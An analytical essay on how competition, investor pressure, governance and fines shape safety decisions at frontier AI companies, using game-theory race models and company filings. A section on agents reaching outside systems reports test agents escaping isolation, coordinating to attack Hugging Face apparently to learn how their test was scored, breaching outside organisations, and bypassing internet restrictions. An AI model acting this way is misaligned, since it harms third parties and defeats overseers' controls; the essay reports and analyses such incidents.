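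Two careful firms can expect 50 each. If only one rushes, there is a 90% chance of no accident, so the expected payoffs are

- for the firm that rushes, 90% × 90% × 100 − 10% × 200 = 61
- for the careful firm, 90% × 10% × 100 − 10% × 200 = −11

If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the chance of avoiding an accident falls to 90% × 90%, or 81%. Each firm's expected payoff is then 81% × 50 − 19% × 200 = 2.5.

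| The firm's own payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | −11 |
| Firm rushes | 61 | 2.5 |

Each firm does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with 2.5 instead of 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither firm is short-sighted, overconfident or unable to pay. A firm that rushes against a careful rival gains 36 from its better chance of winning and loses 25 from the risk of an accident, so it is 11 better off, while its rival is 61 worse off. These figures exclude any harm to outsiders.

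### When rivals cut their costs

Competition can also spread misconduct by lowering business owners' incomes. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that owners value ethical conduct but, as with most things people value, spend less on it when their income falls.

A hypothetical shoe factory has sales of $1 million. Its costs are $900,000 if it employs only adults and $850,000 if it employs children. The owner chooses adults and earns $100,000, which is $50,000 less than he could. His competitors then hire children and cut their prices. If he has to cut his own prices by 8%, he earns $20,000 with adults or $70,000 with children. If he has to cut them by 12%, he must hire children too or lose $20,000 a year, even though he is no greedier than before.

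Shleifer applies the argument to bribery, executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial ventures by universities. A firm that pays bribes to lower its taxes can undercut honest rivals, so this kind of bribery spreads. If bribes only add to a firm's costs, it has a reason to complain to the police. During the technology bubble, some young companies paid their running costs by issuing shares, so honest accounts might have put them out of business.

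He doubts that markets correct this by themselves, since most customers want cheap shoes and an honest firm may fail before opinion changes. Persuasion works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and governments often fail to stop practices that cut costs. Yet he expects competition to improve conduct in the long run because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behaviour, both privately and through law enforcement. Their ideas of what is ethical also tend to become less tribal.

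These replies concern changes over decades, which are little help if the harm is irreversible. Shleifer also relies on examples and does not measure how much of the misconduct was caused by competition. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim. In their model, intense competition does not weaken the ethics of suppliers who judge an action by its consequences, though it may lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers.

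### A race between AI teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

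When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

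The table applies their formulas with e at 1.

| Chance of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this table, the race is more dangerous when every team's capability is public. The leader takes only as much risk as it needs to stop the second team from overtaking it. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so when e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. Adding teams makes close races more likely.

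More teams can also reduce the danger. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks. With five teams, the winner is less likely to be weak, so the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% to 0.5%.

### When firms can respond to each other

Unlike the teams in that model, which choose once, companies can react to each other, and this may make restraint possible if an accident is bad enough. Suppose an accident in the two-firm example costs each firm 330 instead of 200. Rushing against a careful rival now yields 48, which is less than the 50 from caution. Against a rival that rushes, caution yields −24 and rushing yields −22.2, so each firm does best by matching the other. If an accident costs less than 310, both firms rush, and if it costs more than 350, both are careful.

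Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found three similar ranges in a model of two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If λ measures the risk of disaster while racing, then

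- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research
- above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because a firm gains less by outpacing it.

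Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies release models six months after building them, and rivals see them only then, a company that breaks an agreement can race for six months before anyone responds. With g at one half, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger because their teams could use it only to decide how much safety to give up. Here firms can also use it to hold back when their rivals do.

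Firms also need some trust in each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), if two firms each think the other will probably never stop, they race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares a race between three companies with a rule that binds all of them. Each company bears only a third of what the industry would lose in a catastrophe, but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. It accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least

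Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. If the companies all slowed down together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, because one of them would still win the prize.

| Gan's baseline | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
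|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly halts research on more capable models, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. The numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend the assumed 50%, so the calculation can't show that real companies are racing this hard. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

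There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had, and tended to choose it more when they were behind.

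The researchers looked for those last two patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of falling behind was statistically significant in only some analyses. The experiment supports the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. But every participant faced a competitor, so it can't show whether competition causes risk-taking or how much more safely people would have acted without a competitor.

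### What AI companies have said

Heads of frontier AI companies describe their position much as these models do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," as Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

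The following month, Anthropic changed its safety policy so that pausing depended on its lead over rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team likewise takes more care the further ahead it is. This policy is easier to keep than an unconditional promise, which a company in a close race would have strong reasons to break. But it offers the least protection in a close race, where the danger is greatest. If two evenly matched companies followed it, neither would pause. If each instead promised to pause whenever the other did, both could stop.

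In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies from competition.

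These statements fit the two-firm example, in which both firms prefer 50 to 2.5 but neither can reach 50 alone, but they are weaker evidence that the companies would slow down. Later that month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before by going faster.

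### When others really would do it anyway

Musk has said that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Friedman quotes these remarks as an example of the prisoner's dilemma. A firm that argues this way may be right that its rivals will go ahead anyway but wrong that joining them adds no harm. If the rival in the original example is certain to rush, being cautious lowers the firm's payoff by 13.5, and the rival still creates a 10% chance of an accident. But if the firm rushes too, that chance rises to 19% and the two firms' combined payoff falls from 50 to 5.

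The argument holds when a second firm's rushing adds no danger. Suppose the risk of an accident is 10% whether one firm rushes or both do. A firm whose rival rushes then gains 36 by rushing too, however terrible the accident would be, because it faces the same risk either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence and concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe need not deter the competitors. But the reasoning does not justify starting the race. If an accident cost each firm 1,000, a firm that rushed against a careful rival would expect to lose 19, whereas it would gain 50 by staying careful.

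A careful company has a better case for competing when only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, because withdrawing might let a careless team win. If each company's AI can cause a disaster independently, competing doesn't remove the risks from rivals' systems and may make the rivals hurry. In Gan's model, adding a third company raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%.

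One company's restraint can still help. If one of Gan's three companies nearly stops its capability research, the other two slow down somewhat and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it is large for one company to bring about. The company may still refuse, even though its choice makes a difference, because restraint would reduce its own chance of winning.

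A company that calls for a joint slowdown may not intend to take part in one. A firm that intends to keep the agreement would rather have 50 than 2.5, and a firm that intends to cheat hopes for 61, so both want their rival to promise restraint. They differ in how willing they are to be checked, because checks burden the honest firm little but take away the cheat's advantage. A company that says it would stop if others did, but refuses to let outsiders see its unreleased models, may have trade secrets to protect. If it doesn't, it is probably using its rivals as an excuse.

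## Which of these pressures act on frontier AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI face pressures besides competition, but a company can resist pressure. A chief executive whose wealth depends on the share price has a reason to release a model early, but that doesn't prove that she did. Evidence that a pressure influenced a decision has to come from what the company gave up, or refused to give up, and when. Public documents contain far more information about the pressures than about the decisions.

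### Growth that investors have already paid for

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued it at about $1.5 trillion including staff options and restricted shares, or $1.1 trillion without them, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The final proceeds were higher than the $81 billion in that headline, with $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

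OpenAI is still private. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March and, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, at $1.25 trillion in November (cited in Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026). xAI has merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Google and Meta had large, profitable businesses before they built frontier models, so their share prices depend less on AI.

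A rough calculation shows how much growth these prices require. Suppose investors want a 10% annual return for ten years, and the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares. Suppose also that after ten years the company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, and that a quarter of its revenue is profit.

| | Value | Yearly revenue needed in ten years | Multiple of current revenue | Growth needed per year |
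|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at $83 a share | $1.5tn | $780bn | 9.6 | 25% |
| Anthropic in early December | $2.2tn | $1,130bn | 14 | 30% |
| OpenAI in November | $1.25tn | $650bn | 13 | 29% |

Current revenue here means annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic reported $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's figure of $50 billion, for the end of November, comes from unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Such figures can be badly wrong. In late September, Axios's unnamed sources put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, but the Journal's sources say it was already about $50 billion then. The table also depends on the profit margin. If Anthropic kept only an eighth of its revenue as profit, it would need twice as much revenue,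 and growth of 34% a year.

Growth of 25% a year is hard to achieve, but Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. The price therefore doesn't show that its shares are overvalued in Jensen's sense. A company's own forecasts would be better evidence. According to one of the Journal's sources, OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. One disappointing quarter is enough to create the temptation Jensen described, although it is weak evidence of what OpenAI will earn in ten years.

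OpenAI has also committed to spending about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is about $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. If OpenAI can't get out of these contracts, they work much like debt, and its suppliers share the loss if revenue grows too slowly to pay for the computing. Anthropic's commitments are similar, at roughly $800 billion according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

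So both companies have reasons to release new models quickly, and OpenAI's grew stronger in the autumn. These figures don't show that either company released a model it would otherwise have held back.

### What founders and employees have at stake

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price, so a 1% rise in the share price adds about $200 million to each founder's holding. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists 3,378,378 shares sold by each founder in the offering, which brought each of them $280 million but made up only 1.4% of the holding.

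The founders don't seem to have made these sales to get out before bad news, though a large sale would have alarmed buyers, and they may sell more later. They also have little reason to prefer volatility for its own sake, since options make up only about 1% of each founder's holding. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold nothing. About 98% of his holding is in options, but those granted when the company was worth far less would now gain and lose value almost as shares do.

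The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the offer price. A pledge like this weakens the desire to get richer but not necessarily the desire for a high share price, because more valuable shares pay for more charity.

Employees could sell shares even before the listing. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. People who have already sold lose less if a risk goes wrong later. But staff also sell shares to buy houses and pay taxes, so the total doesn't show what they expected to happen to their company.

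Some of the largest investors own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion, and both also hold Anthropic shares. In the earlier example of two firms competing for a prize, an investor who owned both would have 100 if both were careful, 50 if one rushed and 5 if both did. Such an investor doesn't care which firm wins, so it should want both to slow down. But Amazon and Nvidia can't easily insist on this, because their class of Anthropic shares carries almost no votes. Nvidia also profits when developers spend faster, because it sells chips to the industry.

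### People who can override investors

Control of Anthropic is separate from ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the company's directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. On most other matters, a special share gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes. Each founder can give away 98% of their own shares and keep their say over those votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they can almost never decide the outcome.

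OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and a foundation committee can block any action related to safety or security.

Fried and Reiter object to this kind of arrangement in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Both companies take billions of dollars from people who want a profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of that profit to sacrifice. Fried and Reiter accept the usual complaint that guardians may give in to founders, investors and staff who are paid in shares. But they argue that guardians may also do too much, and can hurt investors and defeat their own purpose at the same time.

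When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value during the dispute that followed, and then gave the partner what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. At OpenAI in November 2023, the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors took him back. The directors came under pressure to resign, and several of the researchers thought to be most concerned about safety later left to start rival companies.

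The total cost of a risk includes more than investors' losses. If a model would earn investors $10 billion but do $15 billion of expected harm to outsiders who will never be compensated, investors would release it. A guardian who also counts the harm to outsiders would hold it back, leaving society $5 billion better off. Anthropic makes a similar case in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it expects the trust to make leaders carefully evaluate the dangers of future models instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Such a body exists to override investors, so doing so can't be a fault in itself.

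The guardian still has to judge the harm correctly. If the true harm were $2 billion and she believed it was $15 billion, stopping the release would waste $8 billion. She also needs enough power to prevent others from reversing her decision, and the OpenAI case is most relevant here. Fried and Reiter interpret it as guardians doing too much, but it fits just as well with guardians having too little power, since the staff could undo their decision within days. The employees' shares gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, but they may also have admired him or thought the board had behaved badly.

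Two cases are a small sample, and neither shows what investors would have done with the same power. Also, Ben & Jerry's directors had disagreed with Unilever for about two decades without a public crisis.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design because it has what they call a kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders abolish the trust and remove the directors it chose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* described the same clause as a weakness, because shareholders might override the trust whenever it opposed them. The founders' special share affects both arguments. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. Outside investors have lost much of their power over the trust to the founders, who each own about $20 billion of shares.

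The trust may therefore restrain the founders only as far as they let it. Its four current members come from global health, national security, central banking and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the directors they elect could. If the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees opposed it, the outcome would be better evidence of the trust's power than the filing is.

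The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares in Meta. He too can resist investors who want a quick profit, but Meta has no foundation or trust to represent people outside the company.

Fried thinks share prices could eventually change these arrangements. He told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure kept it from going public at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked state attorneys general to revise the agreement behind that structure. This is only a prediction so far, but such a request would be clear evidence that a valuation had influenced a decision about safety.

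### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). Some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored.

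On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests, beginning in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes this to errors in the test setup. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot.

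The relevant decision is how much time and money to spend on isolating a capable system before running it, since nobody at these companies decided to attack anyone. In each case the isolation failed. Haste could explain the failures, but so could inexperience or an ordinary mistake. Linking them to competition or pay would require a record of someone proposing better isolation and a manager refusing because of the cost or delay, similar to DuPont's "do the study after we are sued." The published accounts of misconfigured tests don't include such a record.

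Anthropic made its breaches public within about four months, whereas DuPont kept its tap-water results secret for many years. Anthropic may have expected the story to come out anyway, since three outside organisations could have noticed the breaches and Hugging Face had just shown that a victim might go public first.

Any reputational penalty investors imposed was too small to stop the companies' valuations from rising. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) gives Anthropic's valuation as $965 billion in May. Over the next six months, it rose about 55% despite four disclosed incidents. This doesn't rule out a penalty, because revenue was growing so fast that the valuation might have risen further without the incidents. But it suggests that an executive watching the share price had little to fear from incidents of this size.

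A worse accident might ruin the whole industry's reputation. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives each company reason to worry about the others, but too little reason to be careful itself, because it would bear only part of the industry's loss.

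The incidents might also come from misjudging the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, cites Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, but someone with that view can still be overconfident about his own company's tests. Trout lists overconfident founders among the industry's problems, along with the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins it. Something similar can happen when companies judge safety. If five companies each study a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases it, even though the typical company judges correctly.

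Repeated incidents can also begin the normalisation of deviance. But in the summer and autumn of 2026, both companies paused work after the breaches instead of accepting them as normal, at least for a while.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted hacking tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press linked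 this decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites, and the Press Trust of India linked it to the 20 September incident.

OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

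Shelving the model is the best evidence of restraint because of when it happened. OpenAI had spent much of the year trying to catch up with Anthropic, and Bloomberg reported that it was seeking $30 billion that week at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position has strong reasons to release a new product and hide its faults. OpenAI later settled for a smaller round at a lower valuation, although Nairametrics attributes this to wider doubts about spending on AI, not to the shelved model.

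Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been good for OpenAI's business. Customers who give an AI agent access to their files and accounts don't want it to exceed its instructions. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from those that hurt bystanders, and expects market pressure to deter the first kind much more effectively. GPT-6.1 Astra could have caused both, so we can't infer from OpenAI's decision whether it would shelve a model that served its customers perfectly and endangered only other people.

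We also can't tell how much the restraint cost. If a new model would add $10 billion a year to revenue, delaying it by two months would cost about $1.7 billion, or 0.13% of OpenAI's value in November. The cost would be far higher if customers left for a rival and didn't come back. By the end of November OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.2, and the Journal's sources blamed its lukewarm reception for the flat revenue. They did not say whether extra safety work had made the model less attractive.

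All these pauses followed an incident or a failed test. They are good evidence that the companies will accept some cost once a danger is visible, but weak evidence of how they would respond to dangers that aren't yet visible. Each pause involved only one company and, where the dates are known, lasted weeks.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down for an extended period only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. This is the most direct evidence that competition has influenced a decision, because the company itself gives competition as its reason. But the filing was written for investors, and a company about to sell them shares had reason to assure them that it wouldn't fall behind.

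### The companies' case for taking the risk

A total-cost analysis must also count AI's potential benefits to people who don't own shares in the companies. HeadTopics' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) quotes Anthropic's hope that AI will speed up science, raise economic growth and "bring cures for major diseases within reach". If that is even partly right, most of the gains will go to patients and customers. The companies may then be taking too little risk from society's point of view, as a drug firm does when it abandons a treatment worth far more to patients than they could pay.

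Delaying benefits this large does a lot of harm. If AI would save a million lives a year, each month of delay would mean about 83,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a month's delay would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 100,000. A month spent waiting, without learning anything that makes the technology safer, would not achieve that. But someone who shares Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% should expect a month of useful safety work to reduce the risk by much more than 1 in 100,000. Counting future generations would favour delay still more.

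The companies also argue that a careful developer at the frontier makes everyone safer. They say somebody will build these systems, so it is better if the leaders include people who worry about the risks, publish safety research and can tell governments what to expect. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI because they thought it was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

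This holds only if the careful company removes more danger than it adds. Suppose its own systems add three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and its competition makes rivals hurry, which adds another four. It must then lower the risk from those rivals by more than seven points.

There is some evidence on each side of that sum. When Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, so one developer's example can influence another. A company's safety research also helps the rest of the industry, though Trout expects companies to do too little of it because their rivals share the benefit. On the other side, OpenAI spent 2026 trying to match Anthropic's success, and Anthropic was itself founded by people who had left a developer they thought was not careful enough. Nobody has measured the three points,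 the four or the seven, and a founder with $20 billion in the company is badly placed to estimate them impartially.

Even if both arguments are sound, they justify building frontier AI, but not every shortcut taken along the way. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Properly isolating the agents would have required some money and perhaps a few weeks, and would barely have delayed cures for patients.

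## Fines, insurance and pay rules

Larger fines can deter firms less than expected, because firms adjust to them. Without such adjustments, a large enough fine should outweigh the cost of spending a few weeks isolating AI agents. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) models how firms adjust.

### How a firm adjusts to a fine

In the model, the government sets the fine, the shareholders set the manager's contract, and the manager then divides the firm's effort between a useful activity and a harmful one. If he puts a share x of the effort into the harmful activity and the rest into the useful one, the firm earns

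4√(1 − x) + 3√x − the fine

and the harmful activity costs society 15√x, after subtracting any benefits. The units are arbitrary, so call them millions of dollars. Without a fine, profit is highest when x is 36%. The firm then earns $5 million, compared with $4 million if it does nothing harmful, and causes $9 million of harm. The manager dislikes effort, so the shareholders give him 0.4% of the profits, which is just enough to make him work at full stretch.

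Suppose the government takes 40 cents of every $3 that the misconduct earns. Under the old contract, the manager cuts back and the harm falls to about $7.7 million. But he also works less overall, because his effort earns him less. The shareholders raise his share to 0.42% to restore his full effort. Some of the added effort goes into the harmful activity, and the harm rises to $8.2 million. The new contract cancels about a third of the fine's effect, even if the shareholders only wanted him to work harder.

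A stricter limit can also increase harm. Suppose the firm pays a fixed fine of $250,000 whenever x exceeds a legal limit. If the limit is 20%, obeying it costs the firm about $80,000 in profit, so the firm obeys and the harm is $6.7 million. If the government lowers the limit to 5%, obeying costs $430,000, so the firm pays the fine instead and goes back to 36%, which does $9 million of harm.

Fining the manager works better if he pays the fine himself. A $40,000 fine is twice what he earns in the model. With the limit at 5%, the shareholders would have to raise his share of the profits from 0.4% to about 9.3% to get him to break it again. That would cost them about $445,000, slightly more than the $430,000 the misconduct is worth to them, so they would give it up. But if they can promise to pay the fine for him, they can keep that gain by spending only $40,000.

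Companies commonly promise to indemnify their managers. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has agreed to indemnify its directors and executive officers as fully as Delaware law permits. Companies also buy insurance for their managers. Delaware excludes deliberate crime and fraud from this cover, but only after a final court judgment, and few cases get that far. CDDRL's *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*, a summary of the research, suggests limiting indemnities and insurance for managers. But authorities sometimes pursue innocent people, and someone who has to bear that risk alone may refuse the job. Admati and colleagues think criminal liability for leaders may be the strongest deterrent because a company can't serve a prison sentence for a manager, but prosecutors seldom obtain convictions.

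Basing the fine on harm instead of profit gives the firm a reason to make its activity less harmful. But the firm then pays a smaller fine for the same amount of activity, so it does more. With a fine of 15 cents per dollar of harm, total harm in the model is $2.8 million. If the firm finds a free way to make the activity 20% less harmful, it more than doubles the amount it does, and total harm rises to $3.4 million. An AI company could similarly increase total harm by making an AI model somewhat safer and then releasing it much more widely.

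All these results assume that misconduct stays profitable after the fine. If the government took all of every $3, the firm would stop. Admati and colleagues assume that governments take less, partly because a huge fine could bankrupt a firm and hurt employees and customers who did nothing wrong. They mention Atkinson's proposed remedy, which is to make the company issue new shares to pay the fine. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. It could pay a $10 billion fine by issuing about 0.6% more shares, without using the money it needs for wages or safety work. The remedy would fail if a disaster made the shares worthless.

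The model also assumes that shareholders gain from the misconduct, so it fits DuPont's pollution much better than accounting fraud, which usually costs shareholders more than it brings in.

### Discounts for confessing

Authorities often reduce a fine if the firm has a compliance programme or reports its own offence. In May 2025 the US Department of Justice promised not to prosecute companies that report misconduct, cooperate and put things right. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan have since announced a programme for financial crimes that spares these companies any financial penalty. The programme applies even if the press has already exposed the offence, according to *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising the case Admati and her coauthors make against leniency.

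One model of fine discounts for compliance programmes assumes that misconduct continues until somebody detects it. The chance of detection in each period is 40% without a programme and 60% with one. In return for the programme, the authorities cut the fine by 40%.

| Fine per $3 earned from misconduct | Expected harm without a programme | With a voluntary programme and a discount | With a compulsory programme and no discount |
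|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $7.1m | $8.7m | $5.1m |
| $1.00 | $13.1m | $10.9m | $9.4m |
| $0.50 | $15.6m | $15.6m (the firm declines) | $11.2m |

When the fine is $2, the programme shortens the misconduct from an average of 2.5 periods to 1.7. But the discount lets the firm keep $1.80 of every $3 instead of $1, so the firm puts nearly three times as much effort into the harmful activity while it lasts. When the fine is $1, the discount affects the firm's profit less and harm falls, though doubling the fine would reduce harm more than the programme does.

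Discounts for self-reporting have a similar effect. Halving a $2 fine for firms that confess raises expected harm from $7.9 million to $9.2 million, and a 90% discount raises it to $11.6 million. The firm does more damage at first and plans to confess in the third period. If the opportunity for misconduct comes only once, a discount can never reduce the harm in this model, because there is no later misconduct for a confession to stop. Admati and colleagues claim only that the effect of leniency is hard to predict, not that it always backfires.

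The case for leniency, which Arlen and Kraakman made in a 1997 article on corporate liability, is that a firm searching for crime among its own staff also produces the evidence against itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an employee commits an offence that earns the firm nothing. The authorities detect 20% of such offences and fine the firm $10 million, so its expected fine is $1 million. A compliance team would halve the chance of an offence, but its records would raise the chance of detection to 60%. The expected fine would then be

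25% × 60% × $10m = $1.5m

so even a firm that hates the crime saves money by not looking for it. If the authorities halve the fine for firms that have a compliance team, the expected fine drops to $750,000, and the firm will pay up to $250,000 for the team.

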